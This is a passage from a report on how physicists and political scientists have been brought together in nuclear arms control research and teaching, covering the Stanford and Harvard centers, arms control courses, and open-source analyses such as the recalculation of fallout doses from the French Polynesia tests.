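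Miller is one of the project's leaders. According to the Belfer Center, he also directs its International Security Program and is editor-in-chief of the journal. Stanford brought the disciplines together by splitting the top job between them, while Harvard relied more on projects and on people who worked in several parts of the center.

### How many fellows were scientists

The share of natural scientists among the fellows is unknown at both centers. Miller gives a total of 400 fellows for Harvard but does not break it down by field. Spangenburg does not say how many science fellows Stanford had, or how many social scientists held fellowships there at the same time.

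Scientists were probably a minority at both centers, judging by the fellows whom speakers recalled at Stanford's anniversary party. Gloria Duffy listed four women who were fellows between 1980 and 1982: herself, Condoleezza Rice, Janne Nolan and Cynthia Roberts. Eden named Michael McFaul, James Goldgeier, Erika Weinthal and Robert Darst from the years around the end of the Cold War. All eight made their names in politics or policy rather than natural science. These recollections are too weak a basis for estimating a percentage, because speakers tend to remember friends and people who became well known, and Duffy's four arrived before the science fellowships existed.

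The balance matters because fellows have different things to learn under the two designs. A physicist who comes to Stanford in mid-career can already do the calculations and has to learn the history, the treaties and the way Washington works. A year of reading and conversation can teach much of that. A political scientist at Harvard would need much longer to learn to analyze a warhead or a radar independently. Harvard's arrangement could train many people to understand technical arguments and know which scientist to ask, but it was less likely to teach a political scientist to produce those arguments. Stanford's arrangement was more likely to produce an expert in both fields, but it was slow because each place went to an established scientist who might well return to the laboratory.

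### What they learned from one another

*Living with Nuclear Weapons*, a 1983 book by six Harvard authors, is a good example of a joint study. Sagan lists his co-authors as Albert Carnesale, Doty, Stanley Hoffmann, Samuel Huntington and Joseph Nye. Doty was a biochemist, and Carnesale was a nuclear engineer who had helped negotiate the first SALT agreement. The other four were political scientists, including Sagan, who received his doctorate in 1983.

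The subject called for technical experts to assess what the weapons could do and whether a satellite would detect a violation, and for political scientists to assess how governments behave in a crisis and what bargains they would accept. The title presupposes that the weapons will remain, which is the starting point of arms control rather than disarmament. Political scientists outnumbered the technical authors by two to one, though the author list doesn't show how the two groups influenced each other.

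The careers of individual members provide better evidence of learning. Nye, a professor of government, co-authored a major study of nuclear power that the Carter administration built into its policy in 1977, according to Blinken. He then went to Washington to lead the government's interagency group on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He could hardly have done either without learning how the fuel for power reactors can also supply material for bombs.

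In the 1970s, the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote an article on controlling chemical and biological weapons for Stanford's journal of international law. He told John Barton, a law professor who helped found the center, that it was the hardest thing he had ever done, because the student editors "tear you apart in absolutely irrational ways." Barton noticed that Lederberg still drew on the article much later, when he was more deeply involved in biological weapons control.

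In the debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative, supporters said that hitting an incoming missile was as easy as shooting at the moon. Drell answered that "the moon doesn't shoot back." His argument belongs to strategy as much as to physics, because even if engineers show that a laser can hit a target under test conditions, a strategist still has to consider how the enemy will respond. Duffy, who told this story in CISAC's transcript, recalled that the center studied the initiative's technological, military and diplomatic effects together. Drell had advised presidents long before the center opened, however, so he may not have learned to think this way there.

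Engineers often add backup parts to make a system more reliable. In a 2004 article in *Risk Analysis*, Sagan argued that this reasoning can fail when the backups are people, and that adding security forces may reduce nuclear security. He and Edward Blandford, a nuclear engineer, later edited a book on the lessons of the Fukushima reactor accident.

By then students were also bringing the physicists and political scientists together. Jessica McLaughlin, who studied management science and engineering at Stanford, wrote her 2005 honors thesis at the center with May as her adviser. Sagan had encouraged the students to use the skills of their majors, and McLaughlin applied Bayesian updating, a mathematical rule for revising a probability as new evidence comes in, to intelligence analysis, using the Iraq War as her case. The center awarded the thesis a prize for policy-relevant research.

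### Where the pairing weakened

Perry told the guests at the 2009 anniversary party that Stanford's mixture of political and physical scientists was unique in the world, but added, "I don't think we do it well enough." He thought the center had the right mixture of people but had not found the right process for making the best use of them. Sagan, then co-director, agreed that it could improve its interdisciplinary work. This criticism is more believable than the praise because people don't usually volunteer it at a party like this.

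One difficulty was that the subject changed when the Cold War ended, which left some fellows with outdated dissertations. The center began to study ethnic conflict and civil wars, and hired Stephen Stedman to lead that research. Physicists can contribute much less to work on a civil war peace settlement than to work on a missile treaty, so the center could keep a scientist as co-director and still do more and more of its work without its scientists.

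The rest of the university was not always encouraging either. Around 1991, when Sagan had an offer from a rival university, a dean advised him to change fields because the problems of security were "pretty much over." A senior colleague outside the center suggested that he would find interdisciplinary research easier somewhere else.

Harvard had no rule reserving a leadership post for a scientist, so whether a scientist led the center depended on each appointment. Ashton Carter, a physicist, led it from 2017 until his death in 2022. The current director, Meghan O'Sullivan, is a political scientist.

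Stanford's rule did not guarantee a scientist at all times either. CISAC's history page still lists Sagan and Rodney Ewing, a geologist who studied radioactive waste disposal, as co-directors, but Ewing died in 2024. According to CISAC's *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026), Fearon, a political scientist, replaced Sagan on September 16, 2026, and the center would announce a second co-director in November. The center's announcements mention nobody in the scientist's seat after Ewing, so the seat appears to have been empty for more than two years.

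Mykel Kochenderfer, an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics, becomes the center's scientist co-director on January 1, 2027. CISAC's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026) describes his work on decision-making software, including research that led to a system for preventing midair collisions. He now applies methods from aviation safety to artificial intelligence. Drell, May and Hecker all came to the job from work on nuclear weapons, as laboratory directors or government advisers. Kochenderfer first encountered the center as an undergraduate, in a course on international security with Sagan.

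## Teaching weapons technology to policy students and officials

Most people who decide weapons policy will never calculate a blast radius themselves, but they need to know what to ask a physicist and notice when the answer moves from physics into opinion. Students who want to become analysts can go further and learn to check claims by doing the arithmetic themselves. Scientists who move into policy can already do the arithmetic, but they have to learn how governments make decisions and which calculations would help.

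Acton left physics research to teach at King's College London, where just over half the students on a master's course in science and security had technical degrees. In *Secure your future* (2008), he distinguished the technical question of how effective verification can be from the non-technical question of how effective it needs to be. Officials who don't recognize this distinction may leave both questions to a physicist.

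### Stanford's course and its textbook

CISAC dates Stanford's arms control course to 1970, probably meaning the academic year 1970–71. *Course Outline for Arms Control Course* (Barton and Lewis, 1969) planned 40 meetings for the winter quarter of 1971 and 20 for the spring. *Arms Control course* (Lewis, 1969) listed the colleagues helping to plan the course: two law professors, a political scientist, a historian, an electrical engineer and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky.

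Judging by their titles, only three of the winter lectures were mainly about technology. Panofsky had one session to cover nuclear testing, its detection, missile defense and MIRVs (missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target). He and the engineer, Allen Peterson, shared a lecture on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the planners hoped Joshua Lederberg would cover chemical and biological weapons. Panofsky was to spend more time on the history of disarmament negotiations, in four lectures that he shared with the law professors.

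In the spring, students would write term papers in small sections, each led by a faculty member. Panofsky, the historian Peter Paret and the law professor Thomas Ehrlich would each explain what someone from his own profession could contribute to policy. Barton and Lewis also assigned Peterson one lecture on the trouble scholars have getting access to information about weapons and another on the consequences of a large nuclear war. This was good preparation for people who would use technical advice, since students would see what different experts knew and the limits of their knowledge, but it offered less practice in checking an expert's numbers.

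The course had no textbook at first. For the winter of 1973, Lewis and Barton assigned a 208-page issue of a student law journal, which included Lederberg's article on biological weapons. The *Stanford Journal of International Studies* reported that the Brookings Institution had reprinted another article from the issue, on SALT, for congressional committees. The textbook Ford funded, the 444-page *International Arms Control* (Barton and Weiler, 1976), came out three years later.

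The textbook, like the course, dealt mostly with politics and law. The second edition of *International arms control* had fifteen chapters, beginning with an introduction and followed by sections on the setting, nuclear and strategic arms control, and regional and conventional arms control. An appendix printed the texts of the major treaties. CISAC faculty still team-teach the course every winter under another name. The center calls the book the standard textbook on the subject and says the course has influenced thousands of undergraduates, but it gives no sales or enrollment figures to support these claims.

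### Fourteen weeks at MIT

MIT offered a course on disarmament and arms control in 1961, a decade before Stanford. Adler reports in *Few Students Attracted by M.I.T. Course* that Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the course, was surprised when only four Harvard undergraduates came to the first meeting.

A graduate course that MIT taught in spring 2009 covered the technology in much more depth than Stanford's original plan. It met for two hours a week and had no prerequisites. MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free archive of teaching materials, lists most of the sessions as questions, beginning with what a nuclear weapon is and how you make one. For the first question, students read *The Los Alamos Primer*, the lectures that introduced newly arrived scientists to the bomb project in 1943. For the second, they read an article estimating North Korea's plutonium production, to see how an outsider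 makes such an estimate.

The next few weeks covered what the weapons were for, how militaries delivered and controlled them, and how to compare two arsenals. In the eighth week the students modeled nuclear exchanges. Their main reading was a 1973 primer by Lynn Davis and Warner Schilling on MIRV and intercontinental missile calculations for people who, in the words of its title, "Were Not Cleared to Ask". They also read a chapter called "Analysis or Propaganda". After that the course turned mostly to politics, including why some countries build the bomb and others give it up.

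This reading list could teach a policy student to check a claim, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Syllabus* required only a 20- to 30-page research paper on an approved topic. A student could apparently finish the course without handing in a calculation.

Other universities have since made technology the main subject of such courses. Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, teaches policy students about weapons and intelligence technologies, from submarines to artificial intelligence. A policy course at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) is meant to give students a "basic technical understanding" of several technologies, and HKUST's *Science, Technology, and Global Security* has a case study on human-level machine intelligence.

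### One large warhead or ten small ones

A policy student can check some claims about nuclear weapons using the rule that the radius of blast destruction grows as the cube root of the yield, which is the energy released, measured in tons of TNT. The energy spreads through a volume of air that grows as the cube of distance, so a weapon needs eight times the yield to produce the same blast pressure twice as far away. The area destroyed grows as the square of the radius, and therefore as the two-thirds power of the yield.

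Suppose a one-megaton warhead, equal to a million tons of TNT, flattens houses out to 7 kilometers. A 100-kiloton warhead has a tenth of that yield. The cube root of one tenth is about 0.464, so the smaller warhead flattens houses out to about 3.25 kilometers. The large warhead covers about 154 square kilometers and the small one about 33. Ten small warheads cover about 332 square kilometers if their circles don't overlap, which is about 2.15 times the area of the large one. The 7 kilometers was only an example, because the ratio is the same for any chosen level of blast damage:

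10 × (0.1)^(2/3) ≈ 2.15

The calculation shows that total megatonnage is a poor measure of how much area an arsenal can destroy. Both forces in the example total one megaton, so under a treaty that capped only total yield, a government could more than double the area it threatened by switching to smaller warheads. By the same rule, ten warheads of about 32 kilotons each, which total less than a third of a megaton, would cover as much area as the one-megaton warhead. An official who hears that a rival has cut its megatonnage by two-thirds should therefore ask how the number of warheads has changed.

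Calculating the area that warheads cover does not show whether a country should make the switch, or whether either side would then be more tempted to strike first. It also does not give the number of deaths, which depends on where people live. For an attack on a hardened missile silo, a warhead's accuracy matters more than the area it covers.

The rule also leaves out fire. Heat from an explosion weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so in perfectly clear air the area a weapon could set alight would grow about in proportion to its yield. By that measure, ten small warheads would have no advantage over the large one. According to OpenCourser's *The Threat of Nuclear Terrorism*, *Whole World on Fire* by Lynn Eden of Stanford's center explains why the U.S. government greatly underestimated the damage from nuclear weapons by failing to predict firestorms. A political science course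 at Reed College lists Eden's work alongside the government's handbook on weapon effects, which gives students both the official figures and a reason to doubt them.

### The school that began in Moscow

Young physicists could easily learn the blast rule, but few in the Soviet Union knew much about arms control in the late 1980s. After Frank von Hippel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev discussed the problem, von Hippel's group and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology held a school outside Moscow for a little over a week in September 1989. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security traces its present school to that one.

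Senior scientists did most of the talking at the first school in 1989. When Princeton hosted the second school the next year, the organizers expected every participant to present research, a format they kept, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs* (2014). The Union took the lead in raising money and organizing the meetings from 1992, when Fudan University in Shanghai hosted. The meetings then moved among cities around the world, including Kiev and Nagasaki. Most of the Chinese researchers at the 1996 meeting in Beijing had not known that anyone else was working on similar problems.

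David Wright, who had helped lead the Star Wars boycott at Cornell, was by then at the Union. In *24th International Summer Symposium on Science and World Affairs*, Wright (2012) described the goal as a new generation of scientists with expertise in arms control, which would be the first such generation in many countries.

In 2020 the school moved to Princeton, which held it online that year and canceled it the next because of the pandemic. The American Physical Society's call for applicants, *Princeton Summer School on Science and Global Security*, was for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science, engineering or mathematics. These participants already have technical training, so the school includes tutorials on how governments make nuclear weapons policy and how scientists can take part.

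Sixteen people from eight countries attended the Princeton School on Science and Global Security in October 2025. Anja Beck, a particle physicist at MIT, spoke about detecting unusual activity in nuclear programs with methods used to find rare events in particle data. Austrian ambassador Alexander Kmentt explained the diplomacy over autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The abstracts show that most participants were already applying their training to security problems (Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, *Princeton School on Science and Global Security*, 2025). The school therefore did not have to persuade many of them that the subject mattered, but it could help them find colleagues and learn how policy works.

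### Eleven days in La Jolla

The University of California's summer program teaches scientists and policy people together. The university's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) started the program in 2003 with a $2.9 million award from the National Science Foundation. IGCC originally planned to support about twenty doctoral students, in two groups, for five years each. IGERT's grant summary, *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats*, describes a four-week summer seminar, two months at the Los Alamos or Livermore weapons laboratory, a fellowship abroad and an internship in Washington. The first seminar had 19 students from twelve departments, and its lecturers included Richard Garwin, Michael May and Scott Sagan.

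In 2007 the program opened to people from outside the university, including staff of the two laboratories. The seminar has since become a much shorter "boot camp". IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2025) lists sessions from July 13 to July 23. On the first morning, Linton Brooks, a former head of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, spoke on how a practitioner approaches nuclear policy. John Scott then had 90 minutes to explain how nuclear devices work and what they do. The afternoon covered deterrence and the legacy of the Cold War.

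Later speakers covered technical subjects such as nuclear fuel monitoring, nuclear forensics (working out where nuclear material came from) and missile defense, but most of the more than thirty sessions were about countries, policies and laws. On the last day, participants heard a lecture on artificial intelligence and strategic stability, spent 90 minutes in a policy simulation, and presented their solutions to the group.

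Nearly a third of the boot camp's 29 participants in 2025 worked at Los Alamos, including a deputy division leader for explosives experiments and the head of public affairs. Others included graduate students and an Australian defense official. The program's director, Neil Narang, wants about half of each class to have technical training, so that the two halves become "fluent in one another's questions". A political scientist won't learn to check a weapon designer's figures from ninety minutes on devices and effects, but will spend eleven days with people who can. The boot camp is therefore better at preparing people to use technical advice well than to check it.

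The 2026 program nearly lost its funding when the federal government froze money it had already awarded, but Longview Philanthropy, a private funder, provided support (IGCC, 2026).

### Evidence that the teaching worked

The organizers' evidence for these programs consists mainly of enrollment figures, lists of alumni and testimony. IGCC counts more than 550 alumni, and Princeton counts over 700 participants since 1989. Neither reports testing participants before and after the program, so the figures don't show whether policy students left better able to check claims about weapons.

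The testimony is about careers more than skills. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who attended the first California seminar, said that without it "there's a pretty good chance I wouldn't be working on nuclear issues today" (Ryan, 2024, *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Enters Its Third Decade*). Bunn (2024) wrote in a Harvard syllabus that former students from another of his nuclear courses work in government departments, foreign ministries and research institutes. Kroenig's account is more useful because he says what might have happened without the seminar, but he is one successful graduate quoted in the program's own publicity.

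People who choose these courses may have been heading for such jobs anyway. Robin Mentel studied the surroundings of young stars for his doctorate, then turned to arms control because of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He was already researching ways to monitor submarine reactors when he attended the 2025 Princeton School.

The Union of Concerned Scientists says the symposiums led to the first independent arms control research center in Russia, the first peace research program in Pakistan and the first university-based arms control program in China. The Russian claim has the most support, since the new center hosted the third symposium in 1991. But students and faculty at the Moscow institute had organized the first one, so the symposiums may have strengthened a group that already existed.

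IGCC could fairly easily estimate how much its boot camp changes the jobs participants later take. In 2026 it chose 32 people from nearly 150 applicants, and many of those it turned down presumably also wanted careers in nuclear policy. It could follow both groups for several years and compare the people it admitted with those who narrowly missed a place.

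## Analyzing weapons programs without classified access

Scientists outside government can often use physics and public data to estimate what a weapon can do or what happened in a test. This is called open-source technical analysis. Frank von Hippel did similar work when he checked the official reactor accident estimate, but weapons programs are harder to study because governments hide more of the evidence.

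### The method

An analyst starts by choosing a question whose answer is constrained by physics. Wind carries the fallout from a nuclear test, and the fallout decays at known rates, so a scientist can still estimate decades later how much of it landed on an island. Physics is much less useful for explaining why a government tested on a particular day.

The analyst then collects public data. Satellite images show construction, budgets show how fast a program is growing, and videos show missiles in flight, such as the Patriots that MIT physicists studied after the 1991 Gulf War. Declassified papers may contain measurements that nobody outside the government has checked. Environmental samples can help too. Princeton scientists showed that tiny radioactive traces in the air could reveal a hidden plant, as Hand describes in *Worriers and Optimists*.

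Next, the analyst builds a model that estimates the answer from the data, and runs it with low and high assumptions to get lower and upper bounds. Outside estimates of countries' fissile material stocks include such bounds. The bounds show whether something exceeded a legal limit only if both fall on the same side of that limit.

Finally, the analyst publishes the data, assumptions and results so that others can look for mistakes. When secret records become public, the analyst checks which assumptions were wrong and revises the estimate.

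### Cornell and the air war in Indochina

Physicists and political scientists in Cornell's Peace Studies Program formed an Air War Study Group to study the American bombing of Indochina using open sources. All of them opposed the war. The physicist Raphael Littauer and the political scientist Norman Uphoff edited the results. The group studied civilian casualties and, unusually for the time, long-term environmental damage. The casualties were probably harder to estimate, because they depended on who was living where the bombs fell.

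The group circulated a preliminary report, *The Air War in Indochina* (Littauer and Uphoff, 1971), before publishing the book. One advance copy, with a three-page typed summary, probably went to the office of Les Aspin, a congressman who later became secretary of defense. Beacon Press in Boston published the revised edition (Littauer and Uphoff, 1972). Neil Sheehan, the reporter who had obtained the Pentagon's secret history of the war, wrote the preface.

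Opponents of the war used the study as a reference during the 1972 election campaign. It also gained a reputation as the most detailed and objective investigation of the bombing, and courses at American military academies still assigned it in the 21st century. The academies' use of the study is better evidence of its quality than its use in the campaign, since they had little reason to favor an antiwar book, but it doesn't prove that the casualty figures were right.

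### Fallout from the French tests

France conducted 41 nuclear tests in the atmosphere over French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. In 2010 it passed a law to compensate people who had been there and later developed certain cancers, but it rejected 97 percent of claims in the first seven years. The state later adopted a threshold that meant it could reject a claim if the person's radiation dose from the tests was below one millisievert (mSv) in a year. People in French Polynesia now receive about 1.4 mSv a year from natural sources.

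The compensation committee took its dose estimates from tables that the military division of France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, had calculated in 2006. Outsiders could not check the tables properly until the government declassified hundreds of documents in 2013. Princeton's program acquired the archive in 2019, and Sébastien Philippe, a French researcher there, worked with a historian and an architecture scholar to recalculate the doses from it.

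In *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (2021), Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed first reconstructed where the fallout went. They used HYSPLIT, a U.S. government program that simulates how particles travel through the air. For each test, they represented the mushroom cloud as a vertical line of radioactive particles, added historical weather data, and followed three million simulated particles. The simulation reproduced the general path of the clouds well but gave only about a tenth of the radioactivity measured in the air on Tahiti. The team therefore used measurements from the archive to correct the doses there.

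The team also compared the CEA's calculations with the original records. Fallout from the first test, Aldebaran, landed on the Gambier Islands. For its highest estimate, the CEA assumed that people drank from the village stream system, where the water would have contained 14,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per liter eleven hours after the explosion. But isolated households usually drank rainwater collected from their roofs.

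Philippe and his colleagues made a rough estimate of the contamination in a household's cistern:

1. About 62 million becquerels of fallout landed on each square meter, followed by 13 millimeters of rain, or 13 liters per square meter. If the rain picked up all the fallout, each liter contained about 4.8 million becquerels.
2. A typical roof of 30 square meters collected 390 liters of this rain.
3. A half-full cistern already held 7,500 liters of water, which diluted the rain about twentyfold, to roughly 240,000 becquerels per liter.

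This is about 17 times the CEA's figure. A survey team had also sampled rainwater on the island six days after the test, and it was about 20 times as radioactive as water from the village system. Mainly because of this correction, the estimated maximum dose for children aged one to two rose from 9.4 to 24.6 mSv.

The 1974 test called Centaure exposed far more people. Its cloud rose to 5,200 meters instead of the expected 8,500, and the wind carried it to Tahiti, where heavy rain brought the fallout down. The CEA had counted only the first day's fallout at Mahina, the island's monitoring station. Including the following days raised the total by 36 percent.

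The CEA had also assumed that the area around the capital, Papeete, got 0.13 times as much fallout as Mahina. The original 1974 map gave a range of 0.1 to 0.3, which was changed to 0.1 to 0.2 in later official copies. Philippe's team used 0.3. The two changes roughly tripled the dose from the air and the ground. For vegetables, the CEA had used values from the least contaminated market on the island, while the team thought it equally plausible that people in Papeete ate produce from the most contaminated district.

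| Age group around Papeete | CEA estimate (mSv) | Revised estimate (mSv) | Upper bound (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 1–2 years | 1.19 | 2.03 | 2.20 |
| 2–7 years | 0.71 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| 7–12 years | 0.61 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| 12–17 years | 0.59 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Adults | 0.45 | 0.94 | 1.10 |

Philippe and his colleagues concluded that about 110,000 people, or 90 percent of French Polynesia's population, might have received more than 1 mSv in a year. The official doses implied about 11,000. The larger figure depends on several high-end assumptions, and adults around Papeete exceed the threshold only at the upper bound. It is therefore an estimate of how many people could have exceeded the threshold, not how many did. It was still relevant to a law that was supposed to give claimants the benefit of the doubt.

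### The French government's response

Philippe and the journalist Tomas Statius published the findings in the 2021 book *Toxique*. Philippe told Princeton University that the book led the French president to apologize in Tahiti, open the archives on the tests and improve compensation. But in June 2025 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that France still needed to ask Polynesia for forgiveness, according to Tahiti Infos' *Les députés adoptent en commission une refonte du régime d'indemnisation des victimes* (2026).

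France's radiation safety authority, ASNR, made its own estimate of the Centaure doses. It used a model of how radioactive substances move through soil, plants and animals, and adjusted the model to fit measurements from 1974. ASNR's *Evaluation de l'exposition radiologique des populations tahitiennes aux retombées atmosphériques* (2025) gives estimated average doses ranging from 0.4 mSv for adults in one district to 5.6 mSv for small children in another, whereas Philippe's team estimated the highest plausible doses. ASNR considered its results reliable only to an order of magnitude, and found that the CEA's and Philippe's results were of the same order.

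This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all three studies relied on the French testing program's measurements. Any error in those measurements could have affected all three results. ASNR also took the composition of the fallout from the CEA.

Mereana Reid Arbelot, a member of parliament from Polynesia, asked ASNR's experts whether science could show that a person's dose from Centaure had not exceeded 1 mSv. Philippe Renaud answered "clearly no", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 13* (2025). He said the CEA had failed to state the uncertainties in its calculation, so the committee had used the results to separate claimants without allowing for the margins of error. He didn't fault the calculation itself.

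His colleague Dominique Laurier added that in a population exposed to 1 mSv, far fewer than one cancer in a hundred would be due to the radiation. The recalculated doses therefore gave the state less reason to reject claims, but they didn't show that the tests had caused most of the claimants' cancers.

On December 1, 2026, parliament gave final approval to a new compensation law by 203 votes to none, with 99 abstentions, according to Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie*. The law removes the 1 mSv threshold. Anyone with a listed illness who spent at least six months in French Polynesia between July 1966 and the end of 1974 now qualifies, and the state cannot dispute that they were exposed. Philippe's team had recommended a similar rule in 2021 for everyone present during the tests, although French law had already worked much like this for a short time in 2017.

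Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, objected that the state would compensate people for risks they had not faced, according to Tahiti Infos' *Essais nucléaires* (2026). She put the cost at at least €2.3 billion. The old system had paid out €108 million by the end of 2025, according to the French Senate.

### The Khan Shaykhun paper

Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel founded the journal *Science & Global Security* in 1989. It publishes peer-reviewed technical studies of weapons, so outside analysts can have their work reviewed by someone who understands both the physics and the policy. In 2019 the journal accepted a paper on a chemical attack in Syria and then decided not to publish it.

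On April 4, 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons traced the sarin to a crater and blamed the Syrian government. MIT physicist Ted Postol and six co-authors used computer simulations to study how the crater formed.

According to *Do Not Succumb to Political Censorship on Syria* (2019), an open letter supporting them, they argued that an improvised artillery rocket with an explosive warhead could have made the crater, rather than a bomb from a Syrian plane. The rebels had no air force, so evidence of a rocket instead of a bomb would have weakened the case against the government. But showing that a rocket could have made the crater doesn't rule out a bomb, and the crater was only part of the evidence about who was responsible.

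Gregory Koblentz, a biological and chemical weapons expert at George Mason University, urged the editors not to publish the paper. He said he wasn't qualified to judge the computer model, but thought Postol's past statements disqualified him and that the paper would be "misused to cover up the [Assad] regime's crimes". His emails appear in *Controversy Over Syrian CW Conspiracy Theory Claims* (2019), published by his university program's Pandora Report. Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts using public sources, criticized the paper in detail. It later analyzed footage of an intact Syrian chemical bomb and argued that the attackers had used one of that type. Bellingcat's objection was more useful than Koblentz's because it concerned the physical evidence.

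The editors at first defended the paper, writing in a note that Bellingcat had made several incorrect statements about it, some apparently based on an earlier draft (*Science & Global Security*, 2019). After an internal review, they found unspecified problems with the manuscript's peer review and revision and withheld it.

On October 12, 2019, the editors returned the paper to its authors. They explained that the manuscript, some reviewers' comments and the authors' replies had become public, so a fair and independent blind review was no longer possible (*Science & Global Security* 2019). They apologized for the oversight and did not rule on whether the simulation was right, but said that confirming or contradicting the authors' claim about the official investigation would take further analysis or new evidence.

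Postol resigned from the journal's editorial board and called the decision a "grievous mistake" (Al-Bab 2019). According to ZNetwork, which took his side, he had served on the board for decades and mentored the three main editors. The paper came out in another journal in November 2020. If ZNetwork is right about the mentoring, the dispute also shows a weakness of refereeing in a small field, where the people judging a paper may owe part of their careers to its author.

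### What outsiders cannot learn

Some information is permanently unavailable. Renaud told the French inquiry that nobody can now collect the data officials failed to collect in 1974. The CEA's 2006 calculations covered only six of the 41 atmospheric tests, so Philippe's team could not add up the doses people received from all of them. Other information exists but is secret, such as how a warhead works or what a government plans to do with it.

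Secrecy also lets officials dismiss outside critics by citing classified data that the critics cannot check, and claim more support from independent experts than those experts gave. In 2009, the French government asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to have experts review the CEA's dose estimates. The reviewers had no access to the original records and said they had assumed that all the data and calculations were correct. The compensation committee later described the results as "validated" by international experts. Philippe's team could challenge this only because the archive had opened.

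Commercial satellites have made it harder for governments to hide large construction projects. When Cornell studied the air war, only governments had detailed images from space. By 2025 anyone with the money could buy images showing individual vehicles, near-daily images of most of the world's land, and radar images taken at night or through clouds. In 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California and the Federation of American Scientists used commercial images to find more than 200 missile silos under construction in western China.

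Satellites cannot photograph what is underground. After the United States bombed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in June 2025, commercial images showed holes in the mountain but not what had happened to the centrifuges below. Governments can also restrict access to images. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images it had been providing from Maxar, an American satellite company. University analysts who depend on a few such companies could lose their access too.

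## Princeton's research on fissile materials and warhead verification

Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel built much of Princeton's research around controlling fissile material. The main American-Soviet treaties limited missiles and bombers, but a government that scraps a missile can keep its warhead, and one that takes the warhead apart can build another from the same uranium or plutonium.

### Why they chose the material

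At the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, Feiveson wrote the first draft of the nonproliferation treaty article that put civilian nuclear programs under international inspection, according to the Program on Science and Global Security's *In Memoriam*. His 1972 doctoral thesis at Princeton, *Latent Proliferation*, was about the security risks of civilian nuclear power, which can give a country much of what it needs for a bomb without the country breaking any rule.

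Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues (2014), in *Unmaking the Bomb*, treated disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism as one problem, because governments and terrorists both need fissile material to build a bomb. They wanted countries to stop producing this material for weapons, stop using it as reactor fuel, and verifiably eliminate their stockpiles.

Scott Kemp, von Hippel's last doctoral student, studied gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and argued that they had brought highly enriched uranium within reach of almost any country. If he is right, controls on technology will stop fewer governments than they used to, and preventing proliferation depends more on the taboo against nuclear weapons.

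### The case against breeder reactors

Most power reactors run on the rare isotope uranium-235. A breeder reactor runs on plutonium and turns the common isotope, uranium-238, into more plutonium than it consumes. This appealed to planners in the 1970s who expected uranium to become scarce. But a country can use the new plutonium only after a reprocessing plant has chemically separated it from the spent fuel. Spent fuel is so radioactive that it is hard to steal or handle. Separated plutonium is much easier to handle, and a government could turn it into weapons before other countries had time to react.

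Feiveson published on nuclear fuel and the spread of nuclear weapons throughout the decade. In a 1979 article in *Science*, he, von Hippel and Robert Williams proposed an "evolutionary strategy" for nuclear power that would improve existing kinds of reactors rather than move to plutonium breeders.

The economic case for breeders turned out to be poor. In 2010, the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), which von Hippel helped found, put worldwide spending on breeders at more than $100 billion. Several countries had separated plutonium to start up breeders they never built. India and Russia still have breeder programs, and China has built a demonstration plant to make plutonium fuel, according to IPFM.

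Princeton's influence on American policy is harder to judge. The Carter administration opposed reprocessing, but Joseph Nye and others were also giving it similar advice. In 1982 the power companies decided not to reprocess their spent fuel, even though a large commercial plant in South Carolina was almost complete. They could have made that decision on cost alone.

### The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

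Reprocessing returned to American politics in 2006, when President George W. Bush announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. The plan called for countries to reprocess and reuse spent fuel in an internationally managed system, which was supposed to reduce waste without helping anyone build a bomb. American power companies were short of storage space because the government had failed to open an underground repository it had promised for 1998.

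Princeton's program wrote a technical critique of the administration's plan with experts at the Council on Foreign Relations and George Mason University who were also funded by the MacArthur Foundation. According to a 2007 review for the foundation, Democrats and moderate Republicans liked the plan's goals but thought that the administration had conceived it in haste and that it might help weapons spread.

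The French company AREVA had told Congress that reprocessing spent fuel would be cheaper than keeping it in dry casks, the large containers that power companies were buying at the government's expense for about $400 million a year. Von Hippel gave about 100 briefings between 2005 and 2008, mostly to congressional staff, explaining that reprocessing would cost far more.

The experts worked with a coalition of advocacy groups that included the Federation of American Scientists and the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Union hired a former Republican congressman to arrange a meeting with the chairman of the House subcommittee that funded nuclear energy research, Republican David Hobson, and the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Von Hippel says the meeting convinced both men that AREVA and the administration had misled them. The coalition helped cut the proposed appropriation for fiscal year 2007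 by about one-third, and the plan for an American reprocessing plant was dead by the time President Obama took office.

The MacArthur Foundation's reviewers reported that congressional staff and advocates agreed the experts had made the cut possible. The staff were well placed to know why Congress cut the budget. But the foundation funded the work under review, the advocates were praising their own allies, and the program kept about two-thirds of the proposed money.

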